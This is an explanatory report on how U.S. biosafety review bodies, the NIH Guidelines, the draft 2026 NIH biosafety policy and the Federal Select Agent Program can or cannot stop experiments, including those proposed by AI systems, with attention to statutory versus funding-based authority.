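# Statutory and Funding-Based Authority of U.S. Research Review Bodies, and Their Power to Stop AI-Proposed Experiments

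## Review bodies, vetoes and the two sources of legal authority

In the United States, committees and agencies review many hazardous biological and medical experiments before researchers may begin them. These review bodies range from local committees at universities and hospitals to offices inside federal departments. Some have authority because an institution accepted federal money on the condition that it submit experiments for review, and others because a law forbids certain work without permission. The two arrangements can look identical to a scientist, who fills in a form and waits under either one, but they differ in whom they cover and in the consequences of starting without approval.

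Suppose an AI system suggests changing one gene in a bacterium whose infections in people are rarely serious, and two laboratories take up the idea. One belongs to a university with a grant for genetic-engineering research from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research. The other belongs to a company that has never taken public money, in a town with no biosafety ordinance. The work involves no animals or human volunteers, and the bacterium is not among the dangerous pathogens and toxins that the government regulates through the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP).

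At the university, the scientist responsible for the project, whom grant rules call the principal investigator (PI), must register the experiment with a local institutional biosafety committee (IBC) and wait for its approval. The NIH Guidelines, which cover research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids (roughly, engineered DNA and RNA), require this. NIH (2024) applies the Guidelines to all such research at a funded institution, "irrespective of the source of funding", so the PI needs approval even if a private gift pays for the experiment. If the PI skips the committee, NIH can suspend or end its support for all such research at the university.

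The company has no such duty, although the bacterium, the gene and the suggestion are the same. NIH only encourages businesses it does not fund to follow the Guidelines. The company may set up its own safety committee, but its managers could overrule or dissolve it, and NIH would have no grant to withdraw.

It is hard to say how much research goes without outside review, as the company's does. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Some of the firms doing this research take NIH grants and others work with select agents, so the share that no outside body reviews must be smaller.

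### Advising, setting conditions and refusing

If a review body can only advise, the proposer still decides whether to run the experiment. The advice may be very influential, and a scientist who ignores it may look reckless after an accident, but the experiment can lawfully go ahead.

Other bodies decide how an experiment must proceed. They might specify the type of laboratory, the protective equipment or the training of the staff. In biology, they usually do this by assigning a biosafety level, a set of precautions graded from 1 to 4. Such a condition can amount to a refusal in practice. If a committee requires level 3 and the building has no level 3 laboratory, the work cannot proceed until someone builds one or moves the project. But the reviewers have not decided that the experiment is a bad idea, and the proposer can still go ahead by meeting the condition.

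Under the NIH Guidelines, a PI submits a protocol for "approval or disapproval", so on paper an IBC can refuse to let an experiment begin if it needs the committee's prior consent. This formal power does not guarantee the committee standing within its institution. In comments sent to NIH in March 2026, ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, asked the agency to establish clear authority and funding expectations for biosafety oversight, comparable to those of other compliance committees. Its members run these reviews, so they have a stake in the outcome, but they are also well placed to notice when a committee's formal power exceeds its practical support.

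### Five questions that define a veto

Here, a review body has a veto if it can stop an experiment before it starts, the proposer cannot override its decision, and ignoring that decision carries a sanction. Whether a body has a veto depends on the answers to five questions.

1. **Whom does the rule bind?** It may bind everyone in the country, everyone in one city, or only institutions that have signed a grant agreement.
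2. **What triggers it?** A trigger is the fact that brings an experiment under the rule, such as receipt of a grant, use of a listed pathogen or testing on people. An experiment can be dangerous and still lack the relevant trigger.
3. **Must approval come before the work?** Some rules require only that the scientist notify a committee when the work begins. A committee that learns of an experiment on the day it starts can object, but it has lost the chance to prevent it.
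4. **Who can overrule the reviewers?** An appeal to a higher public authority is compatible with a veto, because the proposer still cannot decide the matter alone. The harder case is a committee whose own institution can set aside its decision, since a university or company usually wants its scientists' projects to succeed.
5. **What happens to someone who goes ahead anyway?** The consequence may be lost funding, a fine, prosecution or nothing at all. It also matters who suffers it, because a penalty on a university may deter a determined scientist less than a penalty on the scientist personally.

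A review body can do well on four of these and fail on the other. In the opening example, the university's committee can withhold approval in advance, and NIH can back that decision with a serious sanction. But the rule does not apply to the nearby company, so a scientist who moved there could run the experiment without asking for approval. A description of a committee's veto is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who is subject to it.

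### Regulating conduct and buying compliance

The federal government has only the powers that the Constitution grants it. Where Congress has power over a subject, such as interstate commerce, it can pass a statute that permits, forbids or requires certain conduct, and the statute applies to everyone within its terms, whether or not they agree to it. Authority of this kind is called statutory authority. Congress took this route for select agents in 2002, when it ordered the health and agriculture departments to list dangerous agents and regulate work with them. A private company that holds a listed pathogen must follow those rules, just as a state university must.

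Congress also has the power to spend, and it may attach terms, called funding conditions, that recipients accept with the money. In the classic example, Congress wanted a national minimum drinking age of 21 and withheld a percentage of federal highway money from states that set a lower one. A state could keep its lower age and forgo that money. The law article *Conditional Spending* describes Congress in such cases as purchasing "not the usual goods and services, but compliance with a legislative objective".

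The Supreme Court likens conditional federal funding to a contract. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026), the recipient must accept the terms knowingly and voluntarily, and agencies usually enforce them through the funding: an agency may demand correction of a breach, recover funds, end the award or bar the recipient from future awards. An organisation that never applies for a grant is not bound by these terms. Courts also require conditions to be clear and related to the purpose of the spending, among other limits, but Congress otherwise has wide latitude.

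The contract comparison also affects individuals. In *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled that a prisoner could not collect damages from two prison officials personally under a law tied to federal funding. The state had accepted the money and its terms, but the officials had made no agreement with the federal government. Research grants differ from that case in many ways, but the reasoning suggests why funding conditions apply first to a university and reach its scientists mainly through their employer. NIH's rules require anyone it funds for such research to work under an institution that takes on the responsibilities in the Guidelines.

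A university that depends on NIH may fear losing an entire research programme far more than a fine, so a statute is not always a stronger threat than a grant condition. However, a statute also binds laboratories that do not seek government funding.

### Statutes, regulations, guidelines, grant terms and orders

Five kinds of document appear in the rules on experiments, and their names don't reliably indicate their legal force. The table lists their usual features in federal law.

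| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can undo it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Congress, by passing another statute; courts, if it breaches the Constitution | Usually months or years |
| Regulation | An agency, using power that a statute gives it | The agency, through a new rulemaking; Congress; courts | Usually months or years |
| Guideline | An agency or expert body | Whoever issued it | Days to months, depending on the issuer's own procedure |
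| Grant term | The funding agency, within its powers; the recipient accepts it | The agency, by changing its terms; Congress; courts | Days to months |
| Executive order | The president | The same president or a successor; Congress, where it has power over the subject; courts | As little as a day |

A statute prevails over the other four. A regulation made under it binds the public much as the statute does, and the agency that issued the regulation normally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments before changing it. The president can order the agency to begin that process, but an executive order alone does not repeal a regulation.

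A guideline has no legal force of its own, but it becomes compulsory when another instrument, such as a grant term or a regulation, adopts it. The federal manual on laboratory biosafety, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, for example, describes its practices as "advisory" and as a voluntary code, as quoted in William & Mary's *Federal Regulations*, a university compliance page. NIH makes its own Guidelines compulsory through a grant term, set out in its *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, which allows the agency to suspend an award or require prior approval of projects if an institution fails to comply. The older *IBC Frequently Asked Questions* (2009) adds that a local ordinance or state regulation can make the Guidelines mandatory even without NIH funding. Whether a scientist must follow them therefore depends on where the scientist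 works and who funds the research.

Guidelines and grant terms are easier to change than statutes because the agency can act on its own, without a vote in Congress. NIH's procedure allows its director to adopt major changes to the Guidelines after as little as 15 days of public comment, though the agency often moves more slowly. It published its latest amendments in April 2024 to take effect at the end of September. In its *Request for Comment* (2026) on a proposed replacement for the Guidelines, NIH set a two-month comment period and said it plans to wait six months between the final text and its effective date.

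The executive branch can set aside research rules quickly, but replacing them can take much longer. A federal policy on high-risk pathogen research, issued in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May the president signed an order directing the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. NIH then acted through the grant system. On 18 June it issued a notice giving institutions 12 days to search their research portfolios for "dangerous gain-of-function" projects (roughly, those that make a biological agent more harmful), as Elliott (2025) recounts in a law review blog. The federal policy that now defines such research dates from July 2026, some 14 months after the order.

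The order also illustrates that a president needs a basis in statute to impose a binding prohibition on private laboratories. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) invokes authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". An order of this kind directs officials in the use of powers they already have, so the president could tell agencies to stop paying for certain experiments. For research without federal money, he asked only for a strategy to "govern, limit and track" it, as summarized in the law firm Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*.

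### What counts as AI-proposed

An AI-proposed experiment is a laboratory experiment designed or chosen mainly by an AI system, whether people or robots carry it out. In the least automated cases, a scientist asks an AI system for promising genetic changes, picks one and tests it by hand. In others, the system ranks the candidates and chooses the next test after each result, while technicians do the physical work. In the most automated cases, the system sends instructions directly to laboratory robots, and a person may check the plan only in outline. The term excludes experiments in which a scientist uses AI only to edit the wording of a protocol or to analyse results afterwards.

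In the opening example, the university had to seek approval because of its grant and the kind of work involved, and it would have had to do so if a graduate student had thought of the same change. Cases along the range differ in how easily anyone can identify the proposer and the point at which that person should have sought approval. Under the NIH Guidelines, a PI signs the registration document, and research begins when someone introduces the engineered molecules into organisms, cells or viruses. An AI system can therefore produce thousands of designs without starting an experiment. Once it controls laboratory equipment, it can go from design to experiment with no human step, so the PI would need the committee's approval before the equipment accepts the instructions.

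## Institutional biosafety committees and the NIH Guidelines

The grant condition that bound the university in the opening example dates from the first years of genetic engineering. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. In 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments until the risks were clearer. The next year, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, worked out graded precautions. NIH turned these precautions into the first edition of its Guidelines in June 1976.

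NIH paid for much of the research but had no general power to regulate laboratories, so it made compliance with the Guidelines a condition of its grants. This let NIH loosen or tighten the precautions as evidence came in, without new legislation. But companies, which were becoming interested in recombinant DNA, could avoid the rules by forgoing grants.

### The bills of 1977

In early 1977, a committee of federal agencies looked for an existing law that would cover all recombinant DNA research, including private work. It found none and recommended a new law. The most promising existing authority was the government's power to control communicable diseases, but it was hard to apply because nobody had shown that a typical engineered bacterium caused disease.

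Several bills followed. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission to regulate the research, while Representative Paul Rogers's House bill would have given the job to the health department. Either bill would have put every laboratory in the country under federal rules. Their supporters disagreed about whether cities and states could set stricter rules, a pressing issue because Cambridge, Massachusetts, had paused some university experiments in 1976.

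Many scientists lobbied against the bills, with the American Society for Microbiology prominent among them. They feared a heavy regulatory commission and a patchwork of local laws. Their case grew stronger over the summer, as specialists argued that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* in common use was unlikely to cause an epidemic, and new experiments suggested that bacteria might exchange DNA in similar ways in nature. Some disputed that reading of the evidence, but Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill that autumn. A House bill cleared committee in 1978 but never reached a floor vote. The bills most likely failed because urgency faded before their sponsors had settled who should regulate and how far federal law should displace local law.

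NIH later offered companies a voluntary scheme instead, which remains in the current Guidelines. A firm that NIH does not fund can set up an IBC, ask the agency for approvals, and mark its trade secrets for protection if someone requests the records. A company employee on the committee may help review a project in which they have a direct financial interest, as long as they won't work on it, although the same interest would disqualify a committee member at a university bound by the Guidelines.

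### How NIH makes and changes its terms

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments, but it exempts matters relating to grants. In 1971 the health department voluntarily waived that exemption, and its policy was to follow the ordinary procedure for grant rules until it reversed the policy in March 2025. NIH and the department's other agencies may still invite comments on a grant rule, but they no longer have to unless another law requires it. Courts can still strike down a grant term that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers.

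The Guidelines have their own amendment procedure, with a minimum comment period of 15 days. NIH has amended them more than two dozen times since the June 1994 edition. It sorts its decisions into "major" and "minor" actions, and only major actions require an opportunity for public comment. Staff in NIH's Office of Science Policy can move a pathogen to a different risk group or set the containment for an unlisted type of experiment as a minor action, and then notify the committees' chairs.

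Two recent changes to NIH's requirements took effect at very different speeds. NIH (2024) added requirements for research on gene drives, which spread an inherited trait through a population faster than normal inheritance would. The agency had proposed them in August 2023, and they took effect at the end of September 2024, nearly 14 months later. According to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) page, NIH announced on 28 March 2025 that institutions would have to post the minutes of IBC meetings online. This applied to meetings from 1 June, about nine weeks after the announcement. The Guidelines require institutions only to supply minutes on request. NIH put the stricter requirement in its general grant terms, so it bound institutions without an amendment to the Guidelines.

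NIH's terms depend on government-wide grant rules, which are also changing. The Office of Management and Budget proposed a rule affecting research funding in May 2026. In its comments, the biotechnology trade association BIO (2026) questioned the legal authority for several provisions and argued that some conflict with the purposes Congress gave NIH. *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance* (Neely, 2026) reports that the National Science Foundation has drafted new award guidance to match proposed revisions to the general grant regulations. These rules matter for biosafety because they govern how an agency may suspend or end an award, the main penalty that backs an IBC's decision.

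### How an institution comes under the Guidelines

The Guidelines apply to any university, hospital, company or other institution that receives NIH support for recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid research, even a single grant. A university that receives NIH money only for other research, such as surveys of smoking habits, would not be covered.

The Guidelines can also apply when a company tests a gene therapy in patients, if an institution developed the therapy with NIH money and either sponsors the trial or takes part through a collaboration or contract. NIH does not count merely handing over the material as taking part. Other federal departments and agencies have also adopted the Guidelines, as NIH noted in its slides for *Biosafety Modernization Initiative Listening Session 6* (2026), and some cities have written them into local law.

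NIH extended the condition to an institution's privately funded projects in a 1978 revision. Without this extension, a PI could avoid the rule by paying for the risky part of a project from a private gift while using the same rooms, equipment and staff. NIH cannot withdraw money from a project it never funded, but it can act against the institution's NIH grants for recombinant research.

### Who must approve which experiments

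The Guidelines sort experiments into six categories. The table gives the main examples in general terms.

| Type of experiment | What must happen before work starts |
|---|---|
| Giving a microbe a drug resistance it is not known to acquire naturally, if this could compromise control of disease | Approval by the NIH Director and the IBC, after public notice |
| Copying genes for exceptionally potent toxins | Approval by NIH staff and the IBC |
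| Transferring engineered genes into human volunteers | Approval by the IBC at the trial site, plus every other required authorisation |
| Most genetic engineering of disease-causing microbes, much work with whole animals, large cultures and gene drives | Approval by the IBC |
| Some lower-risk work, including certain experiments with plants and rodents | Notice to the IBC, at the latest when work starts |
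| Exempt work, which NIH considers to pose no significant risk or which meets other listed criteria | Nothing under the Guidelines |

The bacterium in the opening example belongs in the fourth row. It is in the second of NIH's four risk groups because the disease it causes is rarely serious. Changing one of its genes normally requires the IBC's approval in advance. The PI files a signed registration document stating where the DNA comes from, what it does, which organism will carry it, whether the organism will make a new protein and what containment the laboratory will use. The committee then independently assesses the containment and checks the facilities, procedures and staff training. If it approves, it notifies the PI and reviews the work periodically. The PI needs new approval to change the experiment later, for example to use a different source of DNA.

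For the experiments in the first row, NIH publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and allows at least 15 days for comments. Both the NIH Director, who can set conditions, and the local IBC must approve the experiment, so either can stop it. Experiments involving toxin genes also need approval from both NIH and the IBC, but NIH staff make the agency's decision with the help of outside experts and without public notice.

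The committee has much less power over notice-only experiments. The PI can start as soon as the committee has the registration, so the experiment is already under way when the committee reviews it and may object. The Guidelines are not quite consistent about these experiments. The list of a PI's duties groups them with those that need prior approval, although the category requires only notice when the experiment starts.

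The Guidelines also limit what an IBC can permit. If they do not explicitly cover an experiment, the committee may not authorise it until NIH decides what containment it needs. The committee usually cannot accept weaker precautions than the Guidelines specify, so a PI who wants to work at a lower biosafety level must, with few exceptions, get NIH staff to agree.

### Who sits on an IBC, and what its refusal does

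An IBC has at least five members, who together must have enough expertise to judge genetic-engineering research and its risks to the public and the environment. At least two must have no other tie to the institution and must represent the surrounding community, such as local health officials or residents active in environmental matters. Some research requires additional expertise. A laboratory working at biosafety level 3 or 4 must have a biological safety officer, who inspects laboratories and sits on the committee. NIH reviews the membership. Members may not take part in reviewing their own projects, except to answer the committee's questions.

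If the committee refuses approval, the PI may not begin. The Guidelines prohibit starting any experiment that needs prior approval "until that research or the proposed modification thereof has been approved" by the IBC, and a dean cannot approve it instead. A university that told its scientist to go ahead anyway would breach the terms of its own grants, so the committee looks fairly well protected, on paper, from being overruled.

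The institution can still influence the outcome in other ways. It appoints the members, pays for their support staff and may set the procedures they follow. It could invite the PI to resubmit, or replace an uncooperative chair when the term ends. None of this breaks the rule requiring committee approval, although outside members and published minutes make crude pressure harder to hide. Some institutions reinforce the committee's decision with their own rules. The IBC charter at UNT Health (2026), a university health centre in Texas, bars work until a registration form has final approval. A scientist there who ignored the committee would violate the employer's rules as well as a federal grant term.

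When ABSA International asked NIH for clearer IBC authority in March 2026, it attached anonymous remarks from surveys of its members. One respondent wanted to give the committees "teeth". Another, apparently writing about a production facility, proposed that management should need an outside regulator's approval to resume work after a serious safety breach, so that managers could not override their own safety officer. These remarks are evidence of frustration, but they don't show how often managers interfere. A third respondent observed that few biosafety professionals taking part in NIH's consultation spoke for their institutions, and took this as a sign that university leaders were not paying much attention.

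### Whether the work should be done at all

An IBC mostly decides how to contain an experiment. It approves "those research projects that are found to conform with the NIH Guidelines", and it must review containment, facilities, procedures, practices, training and expertise. For trials in people, it looks at matters such as how the product is given and whether patients might shed it. None of these points covers whether the knowledge is worth having or whether someone could misuse the results. If a PI proposes a pointless experiment with suitable precautions in a suitable laboratory, the committee has no obvious ground in the Guidelines for refusing it.

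In practice this limit is less strict than it sounds. NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process", and a committee that dislikes a project can often find a real uncertainty about its risk, enough to justify higher containment than the institution can provide. The Guidelines also allow an institution to give its committee wider duties, so a university could ask its IBC to consider misuse or scientific value. But a refusal on those grounds would rest on the university's own authority, and NIH might not back it with sanctions.

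The first edition of the Guidelines prohibited several kinds of experiment outright, including some with dangerous pathogens and potent toxins. NIH later replaced those prohibitions with approval procedures as it grew more confident about the risks. Of the remaining procedures, the Director's review of drug-resistance experiments comes closest to deciding whether work should happen, because it depends on the possible harm to medicine or agriculture if the new microbe escaped control. Even there, the Director asks whether the proposal complies with the Guidelines and poses "no significant risk to health or the environment". That test does not include the experiment's possible benefits.

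A committee that can refuse only on safety grounds can still hold a veto, since the definition used here does not specify the grounds for refusal. But the Guidelines do not clearly give an IBC the power to stop a well-contained experiment on the grounds that its results would be dangerous.

### Sanctions and the Cline case

NIH has two sanctions: it can withdraw funding or require that it approve projects in advance. The approval requirement can also be serious, because it can apply to all the recombinant research at an institution and could delay dozens of laboratories that had done nothing wrong.

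NIH learns of most problems from the institutions it funds. Institutions must report significant violations, accidents and illnesses within 30 days, and some laboratory exposures immediately, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page. Anyone else can report a breach to NIH and the institution. The institution then investigates, usually through its IBC, and sends NIH a full report that recommends any further action. This process draws on local knowledge, but it relies on a university to supply evidence that NIH might use to cut its funding.

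The best-known sanction followed experiments by Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Cline hoped to treat beta-thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia, by putting working genes into patients' bone-marrow cells. He asked UCLA's human-subjects committee for permission in 1979. In July 1980, before the committee had decided, he treated one patient in Jerusalem and another in Naples. He used recombinant DNA, although the procedure he had described to the Israeli hospital did not involve it. The committee rejected his request that same month, unaware that he had already treated the patients.

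News of the treatments came out that autumn, and NIH investigated. It concluded in 1981 that Cline had violated the rules on human subjects and the recombinant DNA guidelines. NIH placed special conditions on his future work and had its findings attached to his grant applications for three years. Cline resigned as head of his division at UCLA and lost NIH grants. The university as a whole kept its federal research support.

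NIH's sanction was serious and affected the scientist personally, although the formal agreement was with his university. Other researchers who depended on grants could see the possible consequences of a breach. But the sanction came months after the treatments, and NIH had no power under its guidelines to fine him. A scientist with private funding and no plans to apply for a grant would have had much less to fear. The case is also an imperfect test of biosafety rules on their own, because a human-subjects committee issued the refusal and NIH relied on both biosafety and human-subjects rules.

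Outsiders cannot easily establish how often NIH has suspended or ended a grant for a biosafety violation alone. They can get the agency's incident reports through freedom-of-information requests, but they can usually learn little from them about what NIH did next. A missed registration might lead only to retraining and a corrected form. If sanctions are rare, that could be because the threat works and institutions take care to avoid them, or because NIH seldom carries out the threat. One respondent to ABSA International's surveys proposed that NIH consider an institution's safety record and its response to lapses when making awards, and nine others endorsed the remark.

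### The draft policy of August 2026

On 19 August 2026 NIH published the draft NIH Biosafety Policy for Research Involving Biohazards, which would replace the Guidelines. The main change is to the criterion for which research is covered. The current Guidelines apply when scientists join or synthesize nucleic acids, but NIH argued in February that risk does not depend only on technique. The Guidelines do not cover a laboratory growing a dangerous, unmodified virus, yet they require a laboratory to register a harmless microbe because it has been engineered.

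The draft policy would cover laboratory biomedical research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves any of several biohazards:

- natural microbes that cause human disease
- genetically modified cells, viruses or organisms other than plants
- toxins, prions and other proteins that can propagate their misfolded shape
- cells or organisms, other than plants, that contain any of these

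Its definition of genetic modification includes lasting changes made by older methods, such as chemicals, radiation or repeated growth of a microbe, so a scientist could no longer avoid review by making the same kind of change without recombinant DNA. But modified plants and deliberate releases outside the laboratory would no longer be covered. NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026) records that participants at an earlier meeting between NIH and the American Society for Microbiology disagreed about plants. Some considered non-biomedical plant research outside an IBC's proper scope, while others warned of a gap in oversight for work that needs no permit from the Department of Agriculture.

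The policy would also cover more institutions. The Guidelines apply to an institution only if it receives NIH money for recombinant research. NIH now proposes to apply the policy to relevant research at any institution that "receives any NIH funding", even if the institution pays for the research itself. A company with a single NIH grant for an unrelated clinical study could therefore have to submit all its covered laboratory work to an IBC. NIH would gain far more influence without spending more, but some companies might decide that a small grant is no longer worth the added requirements, and NIH would then have no authority over their research.

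#### Assurances and levels of review

At present an institution registers its IBC with NIH and sends annual updates. Under the draft, an authorised official would give NIH a written assurance that the institution will comply, and no covered research could proceed until NIH approved the assurance. Approval would last up to four years, and NIH could restrict or withdraw it. NIH would therefore check the institution before any experiment was reviewed. The assurance would also have to state who has authority for the biosafety programme, which might help with ABSA International's complaint about unclear responsibilities.

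Each experiment would then fall into one of three levels of review. NIH and the IBC would both have to approve work with new or newly discovered agents whose appropriate containment is unsettled, as well as first requests to relax precautions for the more dangerous pathogens. The full IBC would review most other work with significant risk. For lower-risk research, one member or a small group could approve the project on the committee's behalf. The current Guidelines do not permit this, according to a table in NIH (2026) comparing the current and proposed rules. These reviewers could send a doubtful case to the full committee and would have to report every approval to it.

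Delegated review would make the review of some experiments less thorough, because the outside members might never discuss the project before it starts. But all three levels require approval in advance, so the category in which a PI need only notify the committee would disappear. Experiments in that category would get a prior check for the first time.

In March, five months before the draft appeared, ABSA International had proposed a similar system, with registration or a quick check for low-risk work, review by designated members for moderate risks, and full committee review for the rest. NIH was more cautious in places. ABSA would have let designated members approve well-understood modifications of risk group 2 microbes, which include the bacterium in the opening example. Under the draft, these changes would generally still go to the full committee.

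NIH would no longer decide on some experiments under the draft, whose list of work needing NIH approval omits the drug-resistance transfers and toxin genes that now require it. Some microbiologists at the meeting with NIH had suggested giving local biosafety officers more autonomy in place of NIH approval for certain experiments, and had compared some toxin work to chemical safety. The separate federal policy on high-risk research, issued in July, may still cover part of this work. Under the biosafety draft, even NIH's review concerns "appropriate containment and biosafety practices and procedures", so the new policy would not have either NIH or an IBC judge whether the research is worth doing.

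Approvals would last at most three years, after which the PI would have to submit the project again. Institutions would have to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours or as soon as they learn of them, and send a full report within 30 days. Failure to obtain IBC approval would be a reportable incident at every biosafety level. Institutions would publish their incident reports, and NIH would publish an annual summary. That could give outsiders a much better count of violations, although the draft does not require the summary to list NIH's sanctions. Institutions could also report near-misses confidentially to a new national data centre, and NIH could not use those reports against their funding unless the event caused an infection or a release into the environment.

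#### Enforcement and the remaining gap

The draft keeps the existing legal basis. NIH would write the policy into the terms of its awards and contracts. If an institution breached those terms, NIH could add special conditions to an award or end it, and the violation might also count against the institution's later applications. The draft creates no fines or criminal penalties, and NIH could not create them through a grant term.

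For everyone else, compliance would remain voluntary. In the notice that accompanies the draft, NIH asks the public for "strategies for encouraging voluntary compliance" at institutions it does not fund. Some firms might comply for public recognition, or because insurers or customers demand it, but any firm could decline. ABSA International wants a common framework for assessing biological risks "regardless of funding source". NIH can write such a framework, but only a federal statute, a regulation under one, or a state or local law could require the private company in the opening example to use it.

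COGR, an association of research universities, says on its *Biosafety & Related Research Issues* page that it urged NIH during the wider consultation to keep its policies science-based. NIH says it considered more than two hundred comments from listening sessions and its website before publishing the draft. It then set 19 October 2026 as the deadline for comments on the text, which its *Comment Form* (2026) still described as a draft. The February timetable called for a final policy in autumn 2026. NIH plans to allow six months between publication and the effective date, so the new requirements could not take effect before spring 2027. Until then, the April 2024 Guidelines govern funded institutions.

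## The Federal Select Agent Program

Congress has passed a statute of that kind for a limited list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents. Keeping or using one in the United States requires federal permission, whoever pays for the work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), no other overarching federal law in this field carries enforceable legal penalties. The bacterium in the opening example is not on the list, so neither laboratory needs this permission.

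### From the 2002 act to the regulations

Congress began by regulating shipments. In 1995, an Ohio man named Larry Wayne Harris ordered plague bacteria by mail from a microbe collection. Prosecutors charged him with fraud because having the bacteria was not a crime. A 1996 antiterrorism law required the Department of Health and Human Services to control transfers of dangerous agents, but a laboratory that already held one and never shipped it did not have to report it.

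After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, the *Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002* moved the 1996 provisions into the main public health statute and extended them to possession and use. The resulting section of the U.S. Code, *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, requires the health secretary to list every agent and toxin that could pose "a severe threat to public health and safety". The secretary must consider how badly an agent harms people, how it spreads and whether treatments or vaccines exist, and must review the list at least every two years. A section of the agricultural code, reproduced by FindLaw, gives the agriculture department a matching duty for threats to animals, plants and their products.

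The two departments carry out these duties through three sets of regulations. Part 73 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers threats to people, part 331 of title 7 covers threats to plants, and part 121 of title 9 covers threats to animals. Some agents, such as the anthrax bacterium, threaten both people and livestock and appear on both departments' lists. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the agriculture department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) run FSAP together.

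The program's requirements depend on which agent is involved, whether or not a grant funds the work. The Department of Health and Human Services' rules, available online as eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, apply to individuals and to any government agency, university, company, partnership or other legal entity. The U.S. Code defines a "person" to include federal, state and local government bodies, so CDC's own laboratories need permission too.

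A company also cannot easily avoid the rules by making an agent instead of buying it. The rules cover genetically modified versions of listed agents and any genetic material that can produce an infectious listed virus, so building such a virus from synthetic DNA requires the same permission as buying a sample. They do not cover dead microbes, agents still in their natural setting or small quantities of toxin. FSAP can also exclude a weakened strain that it considers safe enough, but the rules apply again if anyone restores the strain's ability to cause disease.

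### What a registration permits

An organisation that wants to work with a select agent applies for a certificate of registration. The application lists the agents, the people who will handle them, the planned work and the rooms where it will happen. FSAP reviews the application and visits the site before it issues a certificate, which lasts up to three years. The certificate is valid for one physical location, "for specific select agents or toxins, and for specific activities". A university with a certificate for plague research in one building cannot use it to start work on Ebola virus in the neighbouring building.

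Each organisation must appoint a Responsible Official, whom the government vets. This employee must have authority to act for the organisation and be physically present to see that it complies. This requirement addresses, at least for select agents, the complaint that biosafety staff sometimes lack clear authority within their institutions.

Everyone with access to the agents also needs individual approval. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) checks applicants against criminal, immigration, national security and other databases to identify people the law bars, including those with serious criminal convictions and unlawful drug users. In its annual report for 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program counted 8,902 people with approved access. The FBI identified 18 applicants as barred that year, four of whom appealed and lost.

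Under the regulation, the organisation must apply for an amendment and receive approval before it changes any of this. FSAP reviewed and approved 960 amendments in 2024. These included 126 new "work objectives", which describe what a PI plans to do with an agent, and 551 changes to existing objectives or their attached documents.

These amendments give FSAP a say in research before it starts, but usually not in each experiment. A work objective can cover a long series of tests, and a PI who stays within it can choose the next one without asking again. Registration is therefore closer to a licence than to an IBC's protocol review. The annual report gives only the number of amendments FSAP approved, so outsiders cannot tell how often it refuses one or persuades an applicant to withdraw it.

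FSAP mainly checks whether the organisation can work safely and prevent theft of the agent. The applicant needs a lawful purpose and plans for security, biosafety and emergencies. The regulation does not require FSAP to judge whether the research is worthwhile, but it allows FSAP to deny, suspend or revoke a registration whenever that is "necessary to protect public health and safety". An official could try to use this broad ground against a lawful and well-contained project that seemed too dangerous, and a court might then have to decide whether the ground covers such a project.

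The regulation directs applicants to "consider" the NIH Guidelines when they write the biosafety plan but does not require them to follow the Guidelines. A privately funded company with a select agent must satisfy FSAP that its containment is adequate, but it does not have to set up an IBC.

### Inspections, suspensions and penalties

FSAP inspects laboratories before registration, at renewal and at other times, sometimes without warning. If inspectors find a serious but not immediately dangerous problem, the organisation can agree to a corrective action plan with target dates or fix the problem within 30 days. An organisation that can do neither risks having its registration suspended or revoked.

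Suspension is FSAP's emergency power. The *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, an FSAP guide in a 2020 archive, describes a "cease and desist letter" that stops all work with select agents across an organisation but lets the organisation keep the agents in secure storage. The 2024 annual report adds that FSAP can suspend part of a registration instead of all of it if the problem is limited. After a revocation, the organisation must stop work, secure its agents and follow government instructions on what to do with them.

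An organisation can ask the health secretary to review a denial or revocation. The secretary's decision is final within the department, but a court can then review it. The denial or revocation remains in effect until the final decision, and the organisation's own managers cannot set it aside at any stage.

The law also provides for fines, which Congress capped in 2002 at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation. CDC's *Enforcement of Select Agent and Toxin Regulations* lists these original caps and applies them to each violation. Agencies have since raised the caps for inflation, and they now exceed $400,000 for an individual and $800,000 for an organisation. The health department's inspector general or APHIS investigators handle these cases after a referral from FSAP.

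Someone who knowingly possesses a select agent without the required registration also faces criminal penalties of up to five years in prison, and a person whom the law bars from access faces up to ten. But in 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge of possessing ricin because outdated cross-references in the criminal statute had left the poison out, even though it had been on the regulatory list for years. Congress corrected the error in 2019.

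The table gives the main figures for 2024, the latest year covered by FSAP's annual reports. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) published these figures in September 2025.

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations at the end of the year | 230 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Requests for restricted experiments | 2, both approved |
| Suspensions | 0 |
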